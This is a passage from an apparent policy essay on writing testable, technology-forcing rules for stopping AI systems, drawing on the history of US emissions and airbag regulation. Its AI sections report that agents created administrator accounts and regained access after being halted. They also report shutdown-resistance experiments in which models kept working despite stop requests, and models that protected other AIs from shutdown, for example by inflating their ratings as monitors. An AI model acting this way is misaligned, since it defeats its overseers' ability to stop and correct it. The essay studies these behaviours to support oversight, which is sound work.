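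Ending inference would not have removed anything the models had left behind. OpenAI's staff had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and end six workloads the models had started. On July 19, agents using another model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left. OpenAI could clean only its own systems, and Hugging Face had to find and repair the damage to its own.

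### Whether AI systems resist a stop

A drafter cannot tell from any of this whether a stop would work on a system that obstructs it. Researchers have tried to measure how often current models obstruct attempts to stop them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still answered later problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent after they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

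Thorstad does not find this very alarming. The models were told to finish a task, and nothing indicated that the shutdown mattered. The task was harmless, the persistent resistance came mostly from one model, and a team at Google DeepMind later got rid of the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to allow the shutdown or why it was happening. These are good objections to treating the experiment as a sign of catastrophe, but they are less reassuring about an emergency switch, because the person giving the order may be in a hurry and explain it badly.

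*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) ran a much larger set of tests, 63,000 in all. Each test took a record of an agent partway through a programming task, inserted a request to stop and recorded what a model did next. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its real operator. The tests covered seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six versions of the request at ten points in each task.

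The models usually stopped. On average, they failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on one standard benchmark, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions of real software developers. Failure rates varied widely between models, especially on the second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks. The researchers also ran tests on that benchmark without the signature check, and others with a fake stop request hidden in a file that the model had to read.

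| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

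Without the signature check, the models that stopped most readily also tended to obey fake stop requests. Gemini obeyed 26 of the 32 fake requests. Fable 5 obeyed only one, but carried on after nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. The check removed most of that problem for Fable 5 and reduced it a good deal for Kimi.

In the developers' sessions, 60.8 percent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. Some models explained that the work was nearly done. When Kimi received a warning that its budget was nearly used up, along with an order to stop at once, it decided to finish the job faster.

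This is a milder failure than the one Schlatter and colleagues were looking for. On the two benchmarks the models only proposed their next action and no computer carried it out, so the results show only whether a model would obey a request, not whether it could defeat a switch outside its control. The two studies' rates are not comparable, so the drop from about 90 percent to about 1 percent doesn't measure a year's progress. Both rates may also be too low if models behave better when they recognize a test than they would in use.

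If a company uses one AI system to monitor another and call for a stop, the monitor may protect the other system instead. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all seven acted at significant rates to protect another AI system from shutdown. A supervising model might, for instance, rate another model's performance higher than it deserved.

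### Designs for systems that accept a stop

The theoretical objection to stoppable AI is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, an agent that expects better results from staying on will reliably act to prevent shutdown, even if nobody has given it a wish to survive.

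Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Once asked, an agent may comply despite its preference, as a dog may drop food it wants to eat when told to. An urgent order to stop also suggests that continuing would do harm, which an agent that cares about harm should take into account.

Some researchers have built designs around this idea, modelling the AI as an assistant that is unsure what people want and treats their instructions as evidence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses shutdown as a special case of such an "assistance game", in which the person's wish to switch the machine off is part of the message it receives. The mathematics is helpful, but the design works only if the system aims to do what people want, and a drafter is worried about the cases where it doesn't.

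*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents to have no preference about when they are stopped, but to prefer good work to bad work in whatever time they have. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will never give anything up to change when it stops.

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* gives the example of an AI summarising a legal case. The AI has a 65 percent chance of stopping early, with a summary worth 3 points, and a 35 percent chance of stopping late, with one worth 9, so its average is 5.1 points. It can put effort into changing those chances to 25 and 75 percent, but the effort lowers the score of either summary by 2 points. The average still rises to 5.5, so a system that simply maximises its average score will make the effort. A system that is indifferent to when it stops will not,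 because its summary would be worse whether it stopped early or late.

The researchers trained this behaviour by letting a model choose repeatedly between shorter and longer runs and reducing the reward each time it chose the same length again. They also scored its work against the best result possible in the chosen time. The model therefore got the most reward by mixing the two lengths evenly and working well in both.

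They tried this on four open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). On a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (an even split), models trained this way scored between 0.65 and 0.88, while conventionally trained models scored below 0.06. The quality of their choices within each length hardly changed. When the models faced offers like the one about the legal summary, the share of answers that gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after conventional training.

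These results are encouraging but preliminary, like those from the Opel that was never tested on hills. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns. The researchers reran their experiments in October 2026 after finding that the order of the options had produced part of their earlier results, which shows how sensitive the measurements are to question format. Nobody has yet shown that the training still works in a large commercial agent using real tools on a long task.

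Thorstad objects to this design because an agent that is indifferent to how long it runs will sometimes pass up a longer run that would have been far more useful. This matters only where the agent can influence its own running time, which may well be the case in long business tasks. If the objection is right, it favors a rule that binds every developer, since a company that adopted the design alone would be selling a weaker product.

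Other researchers try to change a model's behaviour while it is running by adjusting the numbers it computes internally. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) applies this to a 0.8-billion-parameter model that must choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios. The method aims to make the model more likely to accept a stop without changing its other answers.

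Only the simplest of these ideas, clear instructions and a signature that proves who sent them, have been tested on leading commercial models. They work well most of the time, but they depend entirely on the model following the instructions.

### Grading the missing functions

A drafter can now put the court's three questions to each function that section 2 found to be missing, in whole or in part.

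Cutting off a category of users mostly requires ordinary identity checks. The technology for suspending a "use pattern" is harder to forecast. Engineers can look for a pattern the regulator has described, but if the rule covers any pattern the government may name later, nobody can list the steps needed to develop the technology, and the requirement fails the second part of the test.

A stop order for AI agents could, in principle, pass from one company to another. Once agents are traceable, each company would need a secure way to receive the order and a duty to act on it. The signature check that Biyani and colleagues used is a small working example of one part of this system. Most of the remaining work is agreeing on a common standard, which can be slow but does not require a discovery. Safe stopping points for open-ended tasks may require one, because engineers have no general method to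 refine.

Resistance does worst on the first question. The EPA could tell the court that everyone accepted the trap-oxidizer in theory, whereas philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether a capable agent will tend to resist and which designs would prevent it. A drafter can name some steps, such as training large agents to accept a stop and checking that they still do so after learning new skills, but would find it difficult to give plausible reasons why those steps should take three years and not ten. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a method that works on one may fail on a more capable successor, whereas a soot filter had the same job in 1985 as in 1980.

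The technology to enforce a stop cannot arrive in time for copies of released weights on existing computers. For future chips, manufacturers would have to design a lock that withstands tampering by the chip's owner, put it into production, and wait for older chips to wear out.

| Missing function | Grade | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a category of users | Engineering remains | Developer |
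| Suspend a pattern of use that the rule describes | Engineering remains | Developer |
| Suspend any pattern the government may name | Research remains | Developer |
| Stop every copy on the developer's own servers | Engineering remains | Developer, cloud company |
| Send a stop order to agents across companies | Engineering remains | Developer, operator, cloud company |
| Halt an open-ended task safely | Research remains | Developer, operator |
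| Make resistance to a stop rare | Research remains | Developer |
| Prove in advance that a capable system will not resist | No known route | Nobody yet |
| Stop released copies on future chips | Research remains | Chipmaker |
| Stop released copies on existing computers | No known route | Nobody yet |

These grades will soon be out of date, and outsiders can't see everything that developers know. The EPA's case was stronger because General Motors' own forecast was in the record. Before setting a deadline, a regulator should ask each developer in writing which steps it thinks remain and how long each will take. The regulator should then publish its own list of steps and times with the rule, so that engineers who disagree can identify which step they think is wrong.

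## Write the requirement as a result that can be tested

A good forecast is not much use if regulators and companies cannot agree on whether the technology has arrived. They can disagree even about a precise requirement if the test for it is loosely specified. The American airbag rule gave exact figures for speed, deceleration and force, but a court sent it back in 1972 because the regulator had specified its crash-test dummy so loosely that two laboratories could get different results for the same car. "Every running copy must halt within ten minutes of an order" sounds easy to check, but it could have the same problem.

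### The crash-test dummy

In March 1971 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Standard 208, which would have required every new car from August 1975 to protect its occupants even if they took no action, such as fastening a seat belt. Only 20 to 30 percent of people then used lap belts, and at most 5 percent used a lap and shoulder belt together.

The standard specified the crashes and the limits for the dummies inside the car. The car would hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour, head-on and at an angle, and a moving barrier would hit its side at 20. In a rollover at 30, every part of the dummies had to stay inside the car. A dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 times the force of gravity, except for very brief peaks. The load on its upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds, and a score for blows to the head, calculated from their strength and duration,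 could not exceed 1,000.

Four American manufacturers and an association of importers challenged the rule in *Chrysler*. The Sixth Circuit held that a standard could require new devices, then considered whether the dummy met the statute's requirement that standards be "stated in objective terms". The judges took this to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must be judged from instrument readings, not anyone's opinion. They borrowed the definition from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group defending the rule.

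The dummy did not meet that definition. NHTSA had adopted a specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers that allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, and the neck's stiffness affected the forces on the head. Two dummies could meet the chest specification and still record quite different decelerations. The specification required little of the head beyond a human shape, room for instruments and a soft covering, and it did not set the covering's thickness. A carmaker could therefore pass its own test but fail NHTSA's and face a fine for every car. The society's own committee had said the document described a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

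NHTSA conceded that the specification was incomplete but called it the best available and promised a better one later. Until then, if a car failed NHTSA's test but had passed a proper test by the manufacturer, the agency would disregard the failure if the dummies had caused the difference. The court called this assurance "illusory" because officials would still have to judge why the results differed. A stop rule that excused failures "due to test conditions" would have the same weakness.

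The court concluded that NHTSA could make companies invent a safety device but not the measuring instrument at the same time. It struck out the paragraph on the dummy and told NHTSA to delay the deadline until a reasonable time after issuing a proper specification.

It also sent back the question of convertibles. A soft-top car could not pass the rollover test, and Congress had wanted convertibles to stay on the market. Developers of models with published weights could similarly never pass a stop test that counted every copy of a model. A legislature might want to ban such models, but it should make that decision openly rather than leave it to whoever writes the test procedure.

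### The dissent and the Ford case

Judge William Miller agreed that the law could demand new technology but would have upheld the whole rule. He thought his colleagues had merged the safety standard with the method of checking compliance, which the statute kept separate. He considered the injury limits objective because they were numbers that could be measured. Nobody had built a more precise dummy because nobody had needed one before the airbag, and Miller expected the two to improve together. He would have let NHTSA set the limits first, get the industry's help with the dummy and publish the full specification a reasonable time before the deadline. He warned that the majority's approach would "postpone indefinitely" a promising device.

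Miller seems to have better understood how such technology develops. In August 1973, about eight months after the ruling, NHTSA issued a full specification based on a dummy that General Motors had developed. But manufacturers still did not have to provide passive protection until the late 1980s, for reasons that went well beyond the dummy.

The majority was also partly right, because engineers cannot tell whether a design is improving if their measurements depend on which dummy they bought. The majority's remedy was to start the compliance deadline when the regulator publishes the test. That would address much of Miller's concern if the regulator also had a deadline for publishing it.

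Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar told Senator Warren Magnuson in a letter that NHTSA proposed to apply the new dummy specification first to manufacturers that chose to install airbags before they had to. General Motors could then go ahead with its plan to build up to 100,000 cars with airbags for the 1974 model year. An AI regulator could likewise try out a stop test with developers that volunteer, and correct the procedure before anyone's legal compliance depends on it.

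In 1973, the Sixth Circuit considered what remained of Standard 208 in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. Until August 1975, manufacturers could install seat belts with an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The belts for the driver and right front passenger also had to meet the injury limits, measured on the invalid dummy. Ford wanted the court to send the whole interlock provision back to the agency. The judges kept the interlock, which Ford and other manufacturers had themselves requested, but ruled that the belts need only meet an older standard, which covered properties such as webbing strength and whether the colour ran.

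The provision survived because another test was available, but that older test measured the belt and not injuries to the wearer. A drafter who names a fallback test for a stop rule should expect a similar loss of information about results. If a court strikes down the main test, the fallback might be an inspection to confirm that a switch exists.

*Chrysler* depended on the words "objective terms", which do not appear in H.R. 9917, so a court would need another ground to overturn a rule under that bill, such as that the rule was arbitrary. But developers would have the same practical difficulty as the carmakers. The bill requires no advance test and sets no time limit or success rate for a stop. On timing, it requires only that a company confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out an order.

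### Four quantities to measure

Other laws are no more exact. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could resume. The EU's phrase "safe state" has no detailed definition. A drafter could make the duty testable by specifying four things to measure.

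**Time from order to halt.** The rule has to specify when the clock starts. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man was trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes while people walked past a marked stop button. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The stop button would have passed a test that started the clock when somebody pressed it. For AI, a regulator should record both the time from the first warning to the order and the time from the order to the halt, although only the second measures the stop itself. The result should be the time for the slowest copy, since an average can hide a copy that never stopped. Governments already set such limits informally. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

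One result to test is the **share of running copies halted**. A company that counts only the copies on its own list will easily reach 100 percent. OpenAI found one more version of its model four days after stopping the others. An examiner could start some copies without telling the staff who operate the stop, then count how many they halt. The cloud company's records would give an independent count of the machines in use.

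To measure the **share of dependent tasks left in a safe state**, someone has to define the safe state for each kind of task before the test. For example, a payment should have either gone through or been cancelled, and a database should contain no half-finished changes. Examiners should also check again a day later, because a program the agent scheduled may start after the agent stops.

A rule could require the stop order to **work even when the operator's own tools have failed**. Examiners would disable the management software or change the administrators' passwords, then give the order. They should test each kind of failure separately, because a backup that works without the passwords may still need the network. Of the four requirements, this one is closest to the emergency that supporters of stop rules describe.

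A company can do well on one of these measures by doing badly on another. Cutting the power to a building stops the AI quickly but may leave hundreds of tasks half done, so the rule needs to limit both stopping time and unfinished tasks in the same test. It also needs to limit false stops, because otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to build a system that accepts stop commands from anyone.

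### The result or the switch

A regulator could avoid much of this measurement by requiring a switch. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) provides some evidence for this approach. When a message asked agents to halt mid-task, 23 percent of them stopped. When the software running the agent checked for the message and ended the session itself, all 120 agents stopped, across six models.

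A rule requiring this kind of enforced stop would be simple to inspect and would help immediately. It would also be a technology-following rule, since one researcher could build the mechanism. The 120 successes are not very impressive, because the software was certain to end the session once it recognised the message. The test used a mock environment and did not include an agent that had started another copy elsewhere or altered the software around it. If the law required this switch, developers would have little legal reason to look for one that works in those cases.

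For most stop functions, it would be better to prescribe the test in detail and let developers decide how to build the stop. NHTSA pointed out that it could legally specify the crash-test dummy's design in blueprints because the dummy was a measuring instrument, not a product it regulated. An AI regulator could likewise specify the kinds of task, the form of the order, the faults that examiners introduce and the rules for counting a success. It should publish the method but keep the specific tasks secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

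Prescribed switches still have two uses. They can serve as a minimum for small operators that lack the staff to design their own. They may also be all a drafter can require when nobody can measure the result, as with a very capable system that resists being stopped. The rule could then require a separate way to cut the power, but it should not describe this as proof that the stop would work.

### How many trials are enough

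AI also complicates the court's definition of objectivity. A dummy should give the same reading in two identical crashes, but developers usually run language models with some randomness, so the same model may stop on one attempt and continue on the next. A drafter who copied the *Chrysler* definition into an AI statute might invalidate every useful test. A second laboratory can still reproduce the failure rate within a margin, which the rule should state.

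Suppose that a stop must fail in less than 1 percent of uses and that examiners run *n* trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, each trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

With any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 1 in 20. When *p* is small, the limit is about 3 divided by *n*.

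| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

About 300 trials without a failure support a claim that a stop fails in under 1 percent of uses, and about 3,000 support a claim of under 0.1 percent. The test is strict for companies near the limit. A stop that fails once in 200 uses satisfies a 1 percent rule, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. The regulator could allow a failure or two and require more trials. It should count every attempt towards the result rather than let a company retake the test until it passes, because a stop that fails in 1 percent of uses would have better than even odds of passing the 300-trial test at least once in twenty attempts.

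The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but trials on one system under similar conditions are not. In one set of tests without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues recorded no failures by Grok 4.6 in 300 attempts. By the formula, its failure rate should be under 1 percent. But the 300 attempts were 50 software-repair tasks, each run with six versions of the stop request. If the task alone determines whether the model stops, there were only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit is nearly 6 percent. The right limit is probably between the two.

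The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole tasks to calculate their margins of error. That is the right approach when there are some failures, but for Grok it gave a range of 0 to 0 percent, because resampling tasks without failures can only produce more tasks without failures. A regulator would be badly mistaken to treat that range as certain.

The requirement should specify the test conditions as well as the numerical limit. In the command-line tests with the signature check, Qwen 3.8 27B did not stop in 21.6 percent of cases when the request came near the start of the recorded work, and in 2.9 percent when it came near the end. A company that chose its own timing could report a rate about seven times lower for the same model. The rule should fix the mix of tasks, wordings and request times in advance, and examiners should report the result for the worst group along with the average.

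Some faults affect every trial at once. If a stop relies on a network connection, 3,000 trials on an afternoon when the network is working will all succeed without showing what happens when the network fails. A company also cannot shut down its whole service 300 times to satisfy a regulator. A workable rule would use thousands of trials on individual copies and tasks, and a few full shutdown drills to look for shared faults. Ten drills without a failure would, on their own, show only that the failure rate is under 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Developers would also have to repeat the trials when they replace a model, because the old results apply to a system that is no longer running.

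### The tests that exist in 2026

None of the available tests is ready to serve as the dummy for a technology-forcing stop rule, although several cover parts of the job.

The closest thing to an official specification is a draft European standard on human oversight, part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards institute, took public comments on it until October 7. The draft covers the time people have to react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and functions for overriding or reversing what a system has done and for moving it to a safe state. It is about thirty pages long and applies to every kind of high-risk system, so it can hardly define a safe state for each one. Suppliers will probably have to write their own definitions, and a company with a complicated agent would then be writing the test its own product has to pass.

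A companion draft on logging, part 1 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from CEN, the European standards body, went to CEN's members in May. Measuring a stopping time requires reliable logs of when the order arrived and when each copy stopped.

Neither draft specifies how many failures are too many. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority must decide this before testing starts. The authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which implies accepting some accidents. Testers would then take samples and calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate, and the system would get a certificate only if that bound was low enough. The company would have to repeat the process after any material update.

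This procedure suits a stop rule well, but the statistical method they recommend does not. It makes small random changes to a neural network's inputs and uses the network's confidence scores to estimate how often such changes would cause an error. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates came within 1 percent of the exact answer. The formal guarantee holds only if the scores follow a bell curve, and they often do not when the inputs are sentences with typing errors. The method also covers only accidental failures, not deliberate attacks, so it would not apply to an AI system that works around a stop.

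The limit also has to be testable. Levy and Perl illustrate their approach with a car's automatic braking and borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They propose using a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate how many samples are needed. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, the formula gives more than two quintillion.

Researchers' shutdown tests are the most direct way to measure whether an AI stops, and they show how much the result depends on the definition of a stop. Munirathinam recorded whether an agent ran any further commands after the halt message, how many it ran and whether it acknowledged the message. Two older OpenAI models always acknowledged a halt message in the conversation itself but still ran about two and a half more commands on average. An early version of the scoring software looked for the word "recuse", which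 was also part of the test account's name, so it credited one agent with acknowledging a message the agent had never received. Munirathinam caught the error because the test included a comparison group of agents that received no halt message.

Biyani and colleagues found a similar problem. On their two benchmarks, most models that failed to stop proposed the next command without refusing or asking for a delay. A regulator that counted only open refusals would have missed most of the failures. Their main tests also count a model as stopped when it replies that it is terminating, but that reply does not prove that the program has ended or will stay off.

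To turn these experiments into a compliance test, examiners would have to run them on a developer's actual systems and check that the processes had ended. They would also need to give the agent a chance to interfere before the order to stop arrives. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that talked its operator out of ever asking it to stop would get a perfect score on their tests.

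## Set a deadline that companies believe

Even a good test won't prompt much research if companies expect the regulator to give them more time. In the early 1970s American carmakers faced two deadlines for technology they did not yet sell. The exhaust deadline led them to put catalytic converters on most new cars in the 1975 model year, though the limits were weaker than Congress had wanted. The airbag deadline slipped for well over a decade. Researchers disagree about the reason, and the answer affects who should have the power to postpone an AI stop rule.

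### One year's grace

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 set fixed dates for cutting vehicle emissions by 90 percent. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had to fall 90 percent below the 1970 limits starting with the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides had to fall 90 percent below their 1971 level starting with the 1976 model year. The new limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides, and a car had to stay within them for 50,000 miles.

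Congress left one way out. A manufacturer could ask the EPA to suspend the limits for a single year. Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, set out the four conditions for granting a suspension:

1. it was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare
2. the companies had made all good-faith efforts to comply
3. the applicant had established that the technology would not be available in time
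4. a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences, and any other information the EPA had, did not indicate otherwise

The EPA had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days of an application for a suspension. Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. The EPA also subpoenaed results from eight other vehicle manufacturers and from companies that made emission controls, which brought the total to 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the 1975 limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles. William Ruckelshaus, who headed the EPA, still refused the suspension in May because he had calculated that the three big carmakers could probably comply.

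His staff estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For Ford they used average factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would therefore emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles by the EPA's factor, comfortably within the limit, and 0.75 grams by the Academy's, more than 80 percent over it.

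The EPA had even less data for General Motors, which had done little testing of the most promising type of catalyst. The agency took the emissions of the company's engines without a converter and assumed that a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would clean them equally well. Its forecast for the three companies rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and this estimate for a hypothetical General Motors car.

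### The cost of each mistake

In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. Judge Leventhal accepted that the agency could count on improvements engineers would make before production began. But the carmakers had supplied the only real measurements, which went against the EPA. The agency therefore had to show that its forecast was reliable enough to outweigh them, and the judges did not think it had.

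Leventhal also asked which mistake would do more harm. If the EPA granted an extra year that the companies did not need, the air would be slightly dirtier for a while. The Academy expected the effect to be small, since 1974 cars already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. If the EPA refused and the companies then failed to meet the limits, it could in theory stop them from selling cars. But about one American job in seven depended on car production, so Leventhal was sure that no government would do that. The EPA would instead relax the limits at the last minute.

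An EPA official had argued that refusing was the safer choice because the agency could correct a refusal later. Leventhal replied that the correction would punish the company that had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the early control systems added to a car's cost and made it drive worse. If Ford tooled up and the EPA then lowered the requirement to what the slowest company could manage, Ford would be stuck making cars that were cleaner than the law required and less pleasant to drive.

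He argued that a limited "safety valve" like the suspension clause makes it easier to be strict about everything else, so he didn't regard the clause as a weakness in the law. He gave the EPA 60 days to decide again and pointed out that it could attach interim limits to a suspension.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could tell a good deterioration factor from a bad one. He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its method before deciding, even if that took another 30 days. His remedy seems better. The 60-day limit was meant to save time, but the dispute over the EPA's hurried calculation lasted until the following spring.

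In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year extension. The national interim limits for 1975 were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide, slightly stricter than the 1.6 and 19 that Ford had proposed. California's limits were stricter, at 0.9 and 9. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the Department of Transportation, describes the interim limits as strongly encouraging the use of catalysts, especially in California.

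### The converters arrive

Carmakers met the 1975 limits with an oxidation catalyst, a ceramic surface thinly coated with platinum, usually mixed with palladium. As exhaust passes over the hot metal, unburned fuel and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. The reaction does not use up the metal, but lead from gasoline ruins it, so in December 1972 the EPA also issued a rule to get nearly lead-free fuel into filling stations by July 1974. That rule covered the oil companies' part of the work, which the EPA left out when it listed the work needed for the diesel trap in 1980.

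Carmakers' researchers had called oxidation catalysts the most promising approach as early as 1957, and three of the four devices that California certified in 1964 were oxidation catalysts. But Dexter mostly credits chemical and metals companies, chiefly Engelhard and Universal Oil Products, with developing them. Late in 1972 Engelhard announced that one of its converters had stayed within the 1975 limits for the full 50,000 miles. Ford dismissed the test because Engelhard had used fuel and oil that drivers would not be able to buy. By then Ford had contracted to buy up to 60 percent of its converters for 1975 to 1977 from Engelhard.

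Chrysler dropped Engelhard as a supplier. Engelhard told the EPA that this was punishment for contradicting Chrysler in public, while Chrysler said its reasons were economic. Suppliers are a good source of information about what is possible, but they need some protection from customers they publicly contradict.

After the suspension, Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the limits at their 1974 level for several years. General Motors, which had sued for more time in 1972, now testified that converters were ready and would save enough fuel to offset their $150 price. Because the converter cleaned the exhaust, engineers could tune the engine for fuel economy again. General Motors' 1974 cars had the worst mileage of any American producer, and the company had invested about $215 million in converters, by one estimate. Congress left the interim limits in place. For 1975, General Motors put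 converters on all its cars, Chrysler on 75 percent and Ford on 70 percent.

An oxidation catalyst doesn't remove nitrogen oxides. Engineers were reducing those by feeding some exhaust back into the engine and delaying the spark, which used more fuel and reduced power. A three-way catalyst adds rhodium, which helps split nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen. This reaction works badly when there is spare oxygen in the exhaust, but the other two reactions need oxygen. All three work well together only when the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. To maintain that ratio, engineers added an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer that constantly adjusts the mixture.

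Early in 1975 a General Motors vice president called the three-way catalyst "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California regulators announced that Volvo test cars had emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. All three figures were below the limits in the 1970 plan. Engelhard made the catalyst, and the German company Bosch made the sensor and fuel injection. The Volvo had only four cylinders and its sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, so the result didn't prove that a large American car could do the same.

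Meanwhile, the deadlines had kept moving. Congress added a year in 1974. In 1975 the EPA added another because it feared that converters would emit dangerous sulfates, but they did not. In 1977 Congress set the dates that finally held and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides.

| | Limit in the 1970 plan (grams per mile) | Model year first set | National limit in 1975 | Year the planned limit took effect |
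|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

### The airbag deadline

Congress did not set a deadline for airbags until 1991. The 1966 safety act told the Department of Transportation to issue standards, so the department could change its own deadlines. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted roughly 60 rulemaking notices on the subject.

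| Decision | When cars would need automatic protection |
|---|---|
| 1970: first rule | July 1973, front seats |
| 1972: amended rule | August 1975 |
| 1975: extension | August 1976 |
| 1976: Secretary Coleman suspends the requirement | No date |
| 1977: Secretary Adams restores it | 1982 models for large cars, 1984 for all |
| 1981: Secretary Lewis delays it a year, then the department repeals it | No date |
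| 1984: Secretary Dole restores it | 10 percent of 1987 models, rising to all 1990 models |

The court ruling on the test dummy explains some of the early delay, but William Coleman suspended the requirement in 1976 because he expected the public to resist automatic protection, as drivers had recently resisted the seat-belt interlock. He had found that automatic protection was technologically and economically feasible, but he proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars instead of the requirement. A year later the department estimated that automatic protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

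General Motors had taken the original deadline seriously. According to Lee and colleagues, it built 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags for field tests in 1973 and ordered 100,000 sensor systems from its supplier Eaton. It sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976, then gave up and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule. Leventhal had feared something similar for Ford, but both weak demand and the moving deadline hurt General Motors.

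The 1977 rule let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. The department expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The department concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might achieve very little, so it repealed the rule.

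Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 they won in the Supreme Court. Justice White reasoned that if one permitted device was useless, the obvious response was to stop permitting it. The department's explanation never discussed requiring airbags alone, and all nine justices agreed that it should have considered this option. The court did not order anyone to install airbags, and it accepted that an agency may drop a rule because of serious doubts about its benefits. But the agency has to give a reasoned explanation based on the evidence, and it has more to explain than if it had never made the rule.

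The requirement returned the next year. Chrysler made airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them in 1989. Automatic belts remained a legal alternative until September 1997, when a law Congress passed in 1991 began to require airbags in all new cars.

### Why the results differed

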